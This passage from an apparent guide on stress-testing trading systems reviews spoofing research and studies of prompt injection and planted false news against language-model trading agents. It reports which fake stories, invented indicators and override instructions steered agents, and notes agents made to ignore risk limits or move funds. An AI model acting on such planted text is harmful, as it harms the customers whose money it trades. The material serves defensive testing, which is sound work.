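*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studies how spoofing affects traders who can respond to it, using a model that Wang and Wellman introduced in an earlier conference paper with the same main title. The market contains 28 or 65 artificial traders, who either ignore the order book or learn from it. The spoofer keeps an order to buy 200 units one price step below the best bid and replaces it whenever the best bid moves. The rest of the book holds only about 12 units per side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

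The traders who learned from the order book lost on average 184 points of surplus (the total gain from trading) in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one, or roughly 1 per cent and half a per cent of all possible gains from trade. Those who ignored the book gained 19 and 40 points, respectively. When Wang and colleagues let the traders change strategies, usually fewer of them learned from the book, but some still did in most markets, so spoofing could continue.

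In an earlier model of spoofing, the spoofer reacts instantly, so its fake orders never fill. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and added a market maker in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. They compared the original spoofer with one they tuned by trying many prices for its genuine sell order and one that learned its prices by reinforcement learning. Both new spoofers earned more and did more harm. A red team that tries only a standard attack may therefore underestimate the danger.

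Spoofing was far less profitable in liquid markets, and slow spoofers were more likely to have their fake orders filled. The fund should run its tests in its least liquid shares and at the quietest times of day. It should also vary the size of the fake order, since Byrd found that larger ones did more harm to traders who read the order book, up to a limit.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

The independent trader Navinder Singh Sarao used fake orders in a real market. According to Gu and colleagues, he placed orders worth 200 million dollars betting that prices would fall, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times, and made 40 million dollars. He made this profit over several years. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2016. Sarao traded the same E-mini futures as the sell program of May 2010, but Aldrich and colleagues thought his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused that day's crash.

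Sarao's case shows that attackers do place misleading orders and can profit from them for years, although it doesn't show which traders or programs misread them. His orders were worth about 8,000 times as much as the ones that misled the Ford forecaster, so the attacker's budget in the test should depend on how deep the market is. He also kept changing his orders, whereas in the simulator by Goldblum and colleagues an order stays until somebody trades at its price, so the search should include cancelling and moving orders.

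### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to change how the system reads the order book. Wu and colleagues replaced the list of occupied levels with market depth, the total number of shares available up to each price. In the example, the depth at 100.70 changes only from 1,100 to 1,102 shares when the attacker adds two. With the usual input, the accuracy of one of their simpler neural networks fell from 70.7 per cent on ordinary data to 57.8 per cent under attack. With market depth, it was 77.5 per cent in both cases. But a fake order for 5,000 shares would still add 5,000 to the depth, so this defence works against tiny orders but not against large ones like Sarao's.

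To avoid fake orders, a system could ignore the order book and read only completed trades, which cost money to fake. But this can reduce traders' gains more than spoofing does. In one of the smaller markets simulated by Wang and colleagues, the traders' total surplus was about 18,200 when they could learn from the order book. It fell to 18,076 with a spoofer present, and to 16,929 when all the traders had to ignore the book. These totals cover all the traders together, so a single fund might lose less by ignoring the book.

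Ignoring only part of the book is a better compromise. Wang and colleagues found that traders who skipped one level behind the best bid and ask did nearly as well as before, while skipping the best prices hurt performance more. A spoofer who learns which level a trader skips can place orders at a different one. Wang and colleagues also tried shifting each order's price by a random amount to correct for misleading beliefs, which improved results whether or not a spoofer was present. These findings depend on one fairly simple learning rule, so a firm would have to repeat the comparison with its own system.

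In adversarial training, developers add manipulated inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. In tests by Nehemya and colleagues, this made forecasters less accurate on ordinary data and only partly protected them against an attack that the developers already knew. When manipulated examples made up 40 per cent of the retraining data, the attacker still got the desired prediction about 70 per cent of the time, down from over 90. Accuracy on ordinary data fell from almost 70 per cent to just under 60. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the forecaster lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

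*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) applies adversarial training to a complete market-making policy. A second program sets market conditions, such as the depth of the order book, to reduce the market maker's score, and the market maker learns to cope with them. The paper changes an earlier version of this game so that orders arrive in clusters instead of independently and trades move the price. The training should prepare a market maker for conditions its developers misjudged, but it doesn't replace a spoofing test because the opponent doesn't place deceptive orders.

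Input checks are meant to catch manipulated data before the system acts on it. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the same perturbation they had to find. One missed most of the manipulated data, and the other raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both got worse as the weeks passed. Comparing prices from several brokers is simpler and would expose an altered feed, but it requires paid subscriptions and produces false mismatches when one feed is slower than another. To catch fake orders, a firm could use the 2025 spoofability model, which is meant as the first layer of a larger detection procedure. If the model flags an order, the fund's program could ignore that order for a few seconds, which costs much less than stopping trading.

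A system can also trade less when its signals disagree. The fund could compare the order-book forecast with one based only on completed trades, and halve its position when the two disagree on direction. Suppose, using invented figures, that the signals agree on 70 per cent of trades, which earn 10 dollars each on average, and disagree on the rest, which earn 4. The rule then lowers average profit from 8.20 to 7.60 dollars a trade, or by about 7 per cent. If a successful attack makes the signals disagree and would lose the fund 50 dollars at full size, the rule saves 25 dollars. It is then worth having if such attacks affect more than about 2.3 per cent of trades. None of the attack studies tested such a rule, and an attacker who knows about it could create disagreement to make the fund trade less.

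It makes sense to switch the input format to market depth first, because this improved accuracy for every model that Wu and colleagues tested with both formats. The other defences all reduce profit or accuracy, or cost money to run, so the fund should rerun the attacks with each defence switched on and keep only those that prevent a loss larger than their cost.

### When the simulator doesn't respond like a market

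All of these results depend on how well the simulator imitates other traders. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for neural networks trained on real orders to generate a stream of artificial ones. For each of five Nasdaq stocks, they inserted a large order, split into 100 small ones, into five such models and measured how the simulated price responded.

Prices in every model responded to orders, but too strongly. The models' impact exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with about 0.5 in the square-root law. For the chipmaker AMD, the overall strength of the impact was four to seventeen times the real figure. Real prices typically fall back to about two-thirds of their peak impact within one or two times the duration of the order, but none of the models showed a credible recovery. In four of the five, the AMD price ended up further from its starting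 point after the buying or selling stopped. In a replay of historical data, prices didn't respond to orders at all.

Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that such a simulator "can reward schedules that a real book would punish". It can also mislead a red team. If a few purchases raise the price too far and it never falls back, a pump-and-dump looks cheaper and safer for the attacker than it would be in a real market, and the developers may work for weeks on a weakness that nobody could exploit. The simulator can also hide real weaknesses. For example, an attacker might buy up each new batch of sell orders and offer the shares at a higher price. This attack depends on sellers refilling the book, and Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the models refill it too little.

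A simulator can produce a realistic order stream and still respond unrealistically to trades. The models that best matched the statistics of real order streams were sometimes further from the square-root law of price impact than the others. A tester should measure the response directly by sending the simulator some of the fund's past orders and comparing the price moves with what happened in the market. Running each attack in a replay, in a market of hand-written traders and in a learned simulator also helps, because these have different faults. If an attack works in only one of them, the tester should find out which reaction it depends on before asking the developers to change anything.

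This check is much harder for fake orders. The benchmark used only orders that trade immediately, so it doesn't show whether the models respond realistically to an order that waits in the book and is then cancelled. The fund can compare simulated impact with the impact of its own past trades, but it can't legally place fake orders in a real market to see how others respond. The best available substitute is market records from days when an exchange or court later found that someone had been spoofing.

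## Testing language-model traders against false news and other text

Trading agents built on language models read news and social media, so a false story can lead directly to a trade. An attacker who publishes one doesn't need the brokerage account that placing a fake order requires, or run the risk that somebody fills the order.

The US brokers Public, Robinhood, Coinbase and SoFi all made AI trading products available to ordinary customers between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to WSB-TV. Robinhood's version, launched on 27 May, lets a customer link another company's agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account, where it can buy and sell shares on its own. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time,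 but they are responsible for whatever it does. Robinhood warns that such strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

On 23 June, seven members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, planted instructions or social media rumours. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They wanted answers by 31 July, but Boston 25 News reported in late August that there had been no public reply. FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* reported that the SEC's chair had told senators in February that "people are still experimenting" with such agents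 and that it was probably too early to tell what was happening at brokers.

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated 136 billion dollars in value, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). That attack depended on a trusted news agency's account. Wang and Saxena tested what someone with an ordinary public account could do to a trading agent.

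### Overriding instructions and planting evidence

Suppose a customer tells an agent to follow price trends and act on important company news. An attacker can publish a post telling the agent to forget its rules and sell, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker can also publish a false report that police have arrested the company's chief executive, which Wang and Saxena call information injection. The agent then does what the customer asked, but on false evidence.

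Common filters against prompt injection look for text that reads like a command. A false report of an arrest doesn't read like one, and it could match a true report word for word. A filter that checks only the text of a single story therefore can't block the false report without also blocking the true one.

### The main experiment

Wang and Saxena built a simple trend-following agent in 130 lines of code. For each decision, it calls GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, once with recent prices, technical indicators, the current position, the available money and a block of news. The model answers with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. They chose a cheap, fast model because news loses its trading value within minutes and a retail customer might run the agent on many stocks every day. Their attacker can post in public but doesn't know the model or its prompt.

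The study covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, all in a simulator with historical data. For the main comparison, Wang and Saxena wrote 25 pieces of false information and 20 overriding instructions, and tested each one ten times on every stock. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares, in any direction. When they reran the agent 150 times without an attack, its decision never changed, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the successes.

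| Planted text | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| One specific false fact | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same claim from several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| All overriding instructions | 13.8% |

Two of the false facts, both about the arrest or confession of a senior executive, changed the decision on all 15 shares in every run.

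A second set of tests, using false reports of 22 kinds of company and market events, suggests that attackers can steer the agent and not just confuse it. Any change counts as a success, but 87 per cent of the 543 successful attacks produced the trade that fitted the story. Most of the others made the agent cancel a planned purchase after bad news. Only vague stories about market mood pushed the agent in a more or less random direction.

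The gap between 62 and 14 per cent probably overstates how well such agents resist overriding instructions. A quarter of these instructions tried to misuse tools, which the tested agent did not have. Excluding those instructions, the average success rate rises to 16.2 per cent. The main tests also labelled the planted text as adversarial. Wang and Saxena repeated some of the false-news tests without the label, which usually raised the success rate, but they report no such test for overriding instructions. An agent that can move money is also a more attractive target for commands. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported case from March 2025 in which somebody allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

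### Wording, position and choice of share

Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the urgent wording from a false report of an arrest. The claim stayed the same, but the report's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. When they presented other claims as unconfirmed, success fell by 60 to 80 per cent. This suggests that the agent judged these stories by how much they resembled breaking news.

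But the drop to zero comes from one story about one share, with five runs per wording, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time it saw the same wording. Wang and Saxena also mention an earlier study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference. The result is good evidence that wording can decide a trade, though not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

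Success also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. An invented indicator panel succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the agent would have done nothing, but only 12 per cent when it was about to buy and already had real indicators that supported buying. False facts succeeded 69 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. Each share had only one starting decision on the test date, so some of this difference may be due to the shares themselves. Average success ranged from 34 per cent for Microsoft to 87 per cent for Amazon, a wider gap than between the most and least successful kinds of false information.

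In a separate test, the attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time when the agent owned no shares and never when it already owned some. The agent was going to sell the shares it owned anyway, so bad news could not change its decision, and the result is not evidence that it can resist such attacks. A tester should therefore include days on which the agent would normally keep its position.

The agent mostly ignored stories that named a different company, which changed its decision only 7 per cent of the time. Adding more news to the feed gave no protection. A false fact still worked every time among 240 other headlines, although these were general market news and none contradicted the claim. Wang and Saxena leave to future work the more realistic case, in which other outlets deny the story.

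### Larger models and teams of agents

GPT-4o-mini is old and weak by late-2026 standards, so Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two better OpenAI models, using five shares and the label.

| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific false fact | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague claim about mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
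| Several supposed sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean over all attacks | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o could check an invented indicator against the real one in its input, but it had nothing to check a report of an arrest against. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, ignored the false facts on the two shares where it planned no trade but often acted on them for the other three. It did worse than GPT-4o on the invented panel, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer in every respect. Each figure comes from only five or ten attack-share pairs, so differences between single cells mean little.

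Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the story carried the label, but did so in 46 per cent of runs when the same story appeared first in the feed as an ordinary headline. The three other models in this test, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, changed theirs in 60 to 72 per cent of runs. A firm that tests its agent with labelled stories could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is immune to them. Wang and Saxena used only three shares and the 12 stories that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

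The study didn't test the strongest models now available, nor did it test GPT-5 without the label. The most important gap in the evidence is that it didn't test agents that can search for a second report before they trade, since a customer's agent at a broker may well have that ability.

Some trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Wang and Saxena tested three of these designs on eight shares, using the same final trading agent in each. In the linear design, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star design, three analysts with different specialties report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. In the debate design, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. The single agent changed its decision in 75 per cent of these tests, the debate design in 74 per cent,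 the linear design in 28 per cent and the star design in 9 per cent.

The false story reached at least one agent's written output in every run, so none of the designs filtered it out. In the star and linear designs, the trader read a cautious summary instead of the original story. In the debate design, the analysts repeated the claim to each other until it looked like a consensus.

Na and colleagues give reason to doubt that a star design is reliably safe. They compared four designs, including one similar to the star, in which a single agent combines three analysts' reports. With GPT-4.1, false news led that design to sell in 5.6 per cent of cases when the attacker wanted a sale, and to buy in 23.6 per cent when the attacker wanted a purchase. With Qwen3, false news led it to buy in 66.7 per cent of cases when the attacker wanted a purchase, though there were only 45 such cases.

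Majority voting varied even more. With GPT-4.1, false news led to a sale in 0.7 per cent of cases and a purchase in 44.2 per cent. Purchases were more common because at least one honest analyst already voted to buy on nearly 45 per cent of the relevant days, so a single deceived analyst was enough for a majority of two out of three. Before relying on a vote, a firm should check how often its analysts are one vote short of a bad decision.

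### Why the success rates can't be ranked

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes small changes to real news, such as a different cause or a wrong figure, and learns from the trading agent's reactions which changes work. The program can also alter part of the agent's prompt, for example to make the agent overconfident. The researchers added altered stories every day over 60 days of Bitcoin data from 2023. Na and colleagues studied attacks by an outsider who alters a tenth of the news or social media posts, and by someone who can rewrite the instructions of one agent inside the system.

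According to Wang and Saxena, *TradeTrap* (2025) disturbs components inside the operator's own system, whereas Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov's *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) alters headlines in ways a person wouldn't notice, by hiding text in them or replacing letters with lookalikes.

| Study | Attacker's access | Target | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Public posts | One agent, 15 shares | Any change in action or quantity | 62% |
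| Liu and colleagues | News feed, part of the prompt, feedback from the agent | One agent with a memory, Bitcoin | Any change in action | 27% |
| Na and colleagues, outsider | A tenth of news or posts | Team of agents, four shares and Bitcoin | Action becomes the one the attacker wants | 19–30% |
| Na and colleagues, insider | One agent's instructions or input | The same team | The same | 14–99% |
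| *TradeTrap* | Parts of the operator's system | Agents trading US shares | Behaviour in backtests | Small changes in text can shift decisions a lot |
| Rizvani and colleagues | One day's headlines | Nine models that rate news, combined with a price forecast | Fall in yearly return | Up to 17.7 points |

Wang and Saxena's measure of success is the easiest to satisfy, so their results don't show that their attack was the strongest. Suppose an agent left alone would buy on 40 of 100 days. An attacker who wants it to buy succeeds on 18 of the other 60 days and changes its decision in some other way on 22 days. By Wang and Saxena's measure, which counts any change, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Na and colleagues would count only the 18 purchases and divide by the 60 days on which a purchase would be a change, which gives 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues also gave their attacker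 far more access than Wang and Saxena did, but the attacker made subtler changes, and a story could affect the agent only if the agent retrieved it from its memory.

The studies disagree about whether commands work better than false evidence. In the tests by Na and colleagues, instructions hidden in social media posts worked slightly more often than false news (24 to 30 per cent against 19 to 22 per cent), although the difference could be chance. The two attacks reached different analysts, so this result doesn't refute Wang and Saxena. Still, one simple agent's resistance to prompt injection isn't a good enough reason for a firm to skip testing for it.

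A high success rate also doesn't mean that an attack causes large losses. The most successful attack in the study by Na and colleagues added text to the input of the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision. It worked more than 95 per cent of the time, yet the typical successful attack cost a 100,000-dollar portfolio nothing, often because the changed decision didn't alter the position. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agent earned 22.3 per cent under the strongest attack and 23.5 per cent without any. Three weaker attacks raised its return to between 40 and 53 per cent because Bitcoin's price happened to move in a way that made the mistaken trades profitable.

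Wang and Saxena saw a similar result when they repeatedly gave a trading agent false good news over two months. The deceived agent ended with an average of $1,309 more on $10,000 of capital, mostly because of one stock, but its largest drawdown rose by 7.9 percentage points. A test that measured only profit would have counted the attack as harmless, even though an attacker had chosen the agent's positions and the market had happened to rise.

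### An instruction with no price for being deceived

"Act on important news" is a coded objective, and it leaves out the chance that the news is false. Suppose acting on a true story earns the fund G dollars on average, acting on a false one costs L, and the story has probability p of being true. The fund should trade only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

or, put differently, if p is greater than L / (G + L). With a gain of 400 dollars and a loss of 1,000, the story has to be at least 71 per cent likely to be true. The instruction contains neither L nor p, so an agent that follows it literally treats every story as certain.

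Training the agent on past profits wouldn't necessarily correct this. If the historical news contains almost no fabricated stories, reacting immediately will look like the best policy, just as selling crash insurance looks best in a period without a crash. False posts are also easy to write, so attackers will publish more of them after the agent goes live if they notice that agents react.

Adding "beware of false news" to the prompt mentions the missing concern without quantifying it, and a story's text often doesn't show whether it is true. For each source that outsiders can alter, the objective statement should also record how much a false story could cost and cap how much the agent may trade on it. The trading code can then enforce the cap regardless of the model's output.

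### Provenance, second sources, delay and position caps

A provenance check establishes where a story came from. The strictest version lets the agent act only on documents that the company has filed with a regulator. This blocks nearly all false posts, but also nearly all true news that breaks elsewhere first, such as the arrest of a chief executive, which the press usually reports before the company does. A list of trusted accounts lets more news through, but it would have accepted the false tweet of 2013, which came from the real Associated Press account.

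Looking for a second source would have worked better in 2013, if that source had its own information. Counting reports isn't enough, because an attacker can post from several accounts, and other sites may copy the story within seconds. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a claim that appeared to come from several sources succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

An agent can also check news against market prices. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent and similar past price movements, attacks succeeded on 11 of 60 days, down from 16, a difference that could be due to chance. A more basic weakness is that if many agents read the same feed, the first ones to believe a false story move the price, and the others then see a price that seems to confirm it.

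The invented indicator panel is much easier to stop. A firm already calculates its own indicators, so its software can remove any that appear in the news before the model reads the text. The firm would lose hardly any true information by doing this.

Waiting before trading gives others time to expose a false story, but if the story is true, the price adjusts in the meantime. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fund waits ten minutes and trades only if nobody has contradicted the story. Waiting reduces its gain on a true story from 400 dollars to 150. Four out of five false stories are exposed by then, so the average loss on a false one falls from 1,000 dollars to 200. The fund could also trade a quarter of the amount immediately and the rest after ten minutes.

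| Rule | True story | False story | Average if 5% are false | Average if 30% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at once | +400 | −1,000 | +330 | −20 |
| A quarter at once, the rest later | +213 | −400 | +182 | +29 |
| Wait ten minutes | +150 | −200 | +133 | +45 |

Waiting is more profitable only if more than about 24 per cent of the stories are false. The share seems to be far lower for news in general, but it may be higher for dramatic claims from unknown accounts, so it makes sense to set the delay by type of source rather than use one delay for all news.

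A position cap limits exposure to a false story even if nobody checks whether the story is true. Wang and Saxena's agent typically put about 16,000 of its 20,000 dollars into a trade because of a false story. Capping positions based on unconfirmed news at 10 per cent of the agent's money would have reduced that to 2,000 dollars. The cap has to apply to the combined total of these positions, because eight false stories at 2,000 dollars each would bring the exposure back to 16,000. It also has to be enforced by ordinary code. Na and colleagues' risk manager was a language model, and text in its input was enough to make it ignore its limits.

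Retail customers depend on the safeguards their broker offers. According to Boston 25 News, Coinbase lets customers cap trade sizes and restrict which assets the agent may trade in an isolated sub-account. Robinhood also uses a separate account, so customers can limit their losses by putting little money in it. Webull connects the agent directly to the main account, and its disclosures don't mention a separate one.

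A cap or delay loses the most money when the fund already owns the share and the bad news is true. The fund might therefore demand less evidence for selling shares it owns than for buying more or betting on a fall. An attacker could exploit this with false bad news, but the fund would usually lose only the cost of selling and buying back. But if thousands of agents followed the same rule, one false story could make them all sell at once. A cap protects each account but doesn't prevent this. Nobody has measured how many agents it would take to cause a serious fall in prices, and Wang and Saxena's simulator couldn't show it because its prices didn't respond to trades.

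Of these defences, Wang and Saxena, Na and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues measured only the price summary and different arrangements of agents. A firm has to test the rest itself, and should use true stories as well as false ones. It can collect real breaking news from after the model's training period, write a false counterpart for each story in the same style, and insert both into the feed without labels. It can then record how often the agent trades on false stories, how often it misses true ones, and what each error costs. Wang and Saxena propose a similar comparison but didn't run their star design on true breaking news. Attacks on that design succeeded 9 per cent of the time, a result that would be much less impressive if the design also ignored nine out of ten true reports.

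## Deciding from the results whether to commit capital

Before testing its trading agent, a firm should decide what failure rate it will accept. Suppose it waits, and the tests show that false stories fool the agent 9 per cent of the time. By then, developers have spent months on the system and the trading desk is counting on its profit, so people will find reasons to accept almost any number.

The criteria should limit the number of attempts as well as fix the pass mark, because each extra attempt gives a bad program another chance to pass. Suppose the fund requires 300 simulated days without a failure, and a version of its program fails on 1 per cent of days. That version has only a 4.9 per cent chance of passing. But if the developers submit 20 equally bad versions, and each is tested on a fresh set of days, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. The test report should also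 include the failed attempts.

### Forbid, cap or accept

The criteria also have to specify what follows from each kind of failure. For the invented fund, they might look like this.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Profit depends on misleading other traders | No deployment at any size |
| An order gets past a hard block, or staff can't stop the program | No deployment until developers fix it and testers repeat the test |
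| An attacker can make the system lose money | Cap the capital according to the worst loss found |
| Trading costs rise faster with size than forecast | Cap the capital at the largest size with acceptable costs |
| The program leaves shares unbought when the spread is very wide | The head of execution accepts the risk by name, for six months |

Manipulation is unacceptable even with less capital, because a program that spoofs with small orders still misleads other traders. If the reviewer reads the orders and still can't tell whether the profit comes from manipulation, the fund should keep the system offline until the developers have blocked the suspicious sequence of orders and the testers have run the system again.

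The combined loss from accepted failures needs a limit. Eight weaknesses that could cost $30,000 each may look tolerable individually, but together they could cost $240,000, more than a fund with a $200,000 loss budget can accept.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the program passes all 300 trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

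(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1 per cent when n is 300. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

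A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean two or three bad days in a 250-day trading year. To bring the bound down to one bad day in ten years, the fund would need about 7,500 clean trials. Those trials would also have to be independent, and simulated days often aren't. If the tester made 300 trials by slightly altering 30 historical days, the evidence may be worth little more than 30 independent trials, which would put the bound closer to 10 per cent.

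The bound is easy to misuse in later calculations. Suppose the fund's old program failed on 3 of 1,000 days, while the new one has never failed and has a bound of 1 per cent. Comparing that bound with the old program's observed rate of 0.3 per cent makes the new program look three times as bad. Calculated the same way, the old program's bound is about 0.8 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If four components each pass 300 separate trials, adding their bounds gives 4 per cent, but the same trials support a bound of about 1 per cent on the sum of the four failure rates.

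Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to be candid than conservative, and to use whatever else is known. For example, the fund might expect a failure on about one day in 200, based on similar programs, and give that experience the weight of 200 trials. After 300 clean trials, its estimate becomes one in 500, or 0.2 per cent. This estimate is more sensible than the bound for estimating average losses, as long as the earlier programs were similar.

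### Reporting the worst case and the search

All of these figures depend on live trading resembling the trials, which an attacker can prevent. The eleven orders that exploited the simple market maker would occur by chance about once in 26 years, so 300 random days have roughly a 95 per cent chance of missing them, but a trader who knows about the exploit can send them every morning.

The fund therefore needs both the average result and the worst case the red team found. The worst case means little unless the reader knows how hard the team looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A trading firm can answer similar questions in a short table (the figures are invented).

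| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 random days | No failures, upper bound of about 1% per day |
| Worst attack found | Loss of 4% of deployed capital |
| Search effort | 100,000 simulated attacks, three search methods, two testers for ten days, full access to the code |
| Worst loss after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attacks | 2.5%, 3.8%, 4.0% |
| Not tested | False news, an altered data feed |

The fourth row helps the fund decide whether to continue testing. Here the last 90,000 attacks added very little, whereas a sequence of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.0 per cent would suggest that the testers had stopped too early. But a search can also level off because its method is stuck. The fund can check for this by planting a known flaw, such as a quoting rule like Timber Hill's, in a copy of the system without telling the testers. If they miss it, their clean results deserve much less weight.

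### From the worst loss to an amount of capital

The fund can now calculate how much capital to risk. If w is the worst loss found, as a share of deployed capital, B the loss budget and s a safety factor, the initial capital K should satisfy

K ≤ B / (s × w)

With a worst loss of 4 per cent, a budget of 200,000 dollars and a safety factor of 3, the fund should deploy at most 200,000 / (3 × 0.04), or about 1.67 million dollars. The worst known attack would then cost about 67,000 dollars, a third of the budget.

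The factor of 3 is a judgment and can't be calculated from the test results. It allows for undiscovered attacks and errors in the simulator, and no one can measure how large these are. A factor of 2 would allow 2.5 million dollars, and a factor of 5 would allow 1 million. The fund might choose a higher factor after a short search or for a thinly traded share, and a lower one after outside testers have failed to find anything worse.

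The factor of 3 leaves room for one attack three times as bad as the worst one found, or for the known attack to succeed three times, but not both. The two Norwegian day traders profited from Timber Hill's program dozens of times. An automatic stop once losses reach, say, $100,000 would probably help more against repeated attacks than raising the factor from 3 to 4.

It is also best to keep the safety margin in one place and be candid about the other figures. Suppose the tester rounds the worst loss up to 6 per cent and the risk manager quietly lowers the budget to 150,000 dollars. With the factor still at 3, the permitted capital falls to about 833,000 dollars, and the person who approves it doesn't know that the real margin is twice as large as intended.

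The formula assumes that the percentage loss stays the same as the fund adds capital. Suppose the testers measured the 4 per cent loss with 500,000 dollars deployed, and that percentage grows with the square root of the capital deployed, as price impact roughly does. At 1.67 million dollars, the attack would cost 7.3 per cent, or about 122,000 dollars, and the safety factor would fall to 1.6. Keeping the factor at 3 would limit the fund to about 1.12 million dollars. The testers should therefore repeat the worst attack at the proposed size before anyone approves the capital.

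### Safeguards after approval

The calculated amount is a maximum, so the fund can start with a live pilot of perhaps 50,000 dollars and increase it in steps. A pilot is good for measuring fills and costs. Before each increase, staff can write down the price impact they expect, then compare it with the actual impact afterward. Some firms in the FCA's review documented each stage of deployment, with clear evidence that senior staff had approved it.

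A pilot without failures gives little evidence about rare ones. After 30 such days, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the daily failure rate is still about 10 per cent. The pilot gives even less evidence about attacks, because other traders have little reason to study a program that trades only 50,000 dollars. They may start trying to exploit it only after the fund scales it up, so the loss limits and monitoring should stay in place after the pilot ends.

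Hard blocks matter most when people make mistakes under pressure. The FCA (2024) reports that two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of Citigroup's failed basket trade. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that the software had no hard block on an order's total value, and that such a block would have stopped the entire basket.

ESMA expects firms to prevent traders from splitting an order to get around a hard block. A colleague's consent isn't enough to override the block unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly and involves risk management and compliance in any change. In RTS 6, the European Commission allows an exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if risk management verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

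For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring traders to take a deliberate step to dismiss the warning, such as entering the order again. This works only when a human trader is placing the order. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. When an agent trades alone, the fund could automatically halve any order that crosses the lower threshold and alert the staff who monitor the agent.

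Limits also have to apply at every level where orders can add up. Even with the fund's caps on parent and child orders, a strategy stuck in a loop could send a new parent order for 150,000 dollars every minute and spend the full 1.67 million in about eleven minutes. A hard cap on the system's total position would stop this buildup.

In case all of this fails, RTS 6 requires the firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The firm also has to know which algorithm sent each order. Cancelling orders doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new ones, so staff should cut its connection at the same time. Cancelling orders also leaves existing positions open. A fund that stops halfway through a hedge still owns unhedged shares, and selling them all at once could cause the kind of disorder the shutdown was meant to prevent. RTS 6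 therefore requires a plan for the remaining orders and positions, and a yearly test of the arrangements. If an outside company runs the algorithm, ESMA wants the firm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

People can't use a kill function fast enough to replace automatic limits. RTS 6 allows up to five seconds for an alert to reach monitoring staff. At the average rate of Knight Capital's 2012 losses, a five-second delay would cost about $850,000, and someone would then have to read the alert and decide what to do. The Bank of England is also exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), but a firm shouldn't count on anyone else to stop its program in time.

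### What reopens the review

Approval applies to the system that the testers examined, in the market for which they examined it. Four changes should always reopen it.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The policy earns its reward in the same way | Saved attacks, a fresh search, a reading of the highest-scoring days |
| New market | Other traders and price impact resemble those in the tests | Simulator checks, attacks and the capital calculation |
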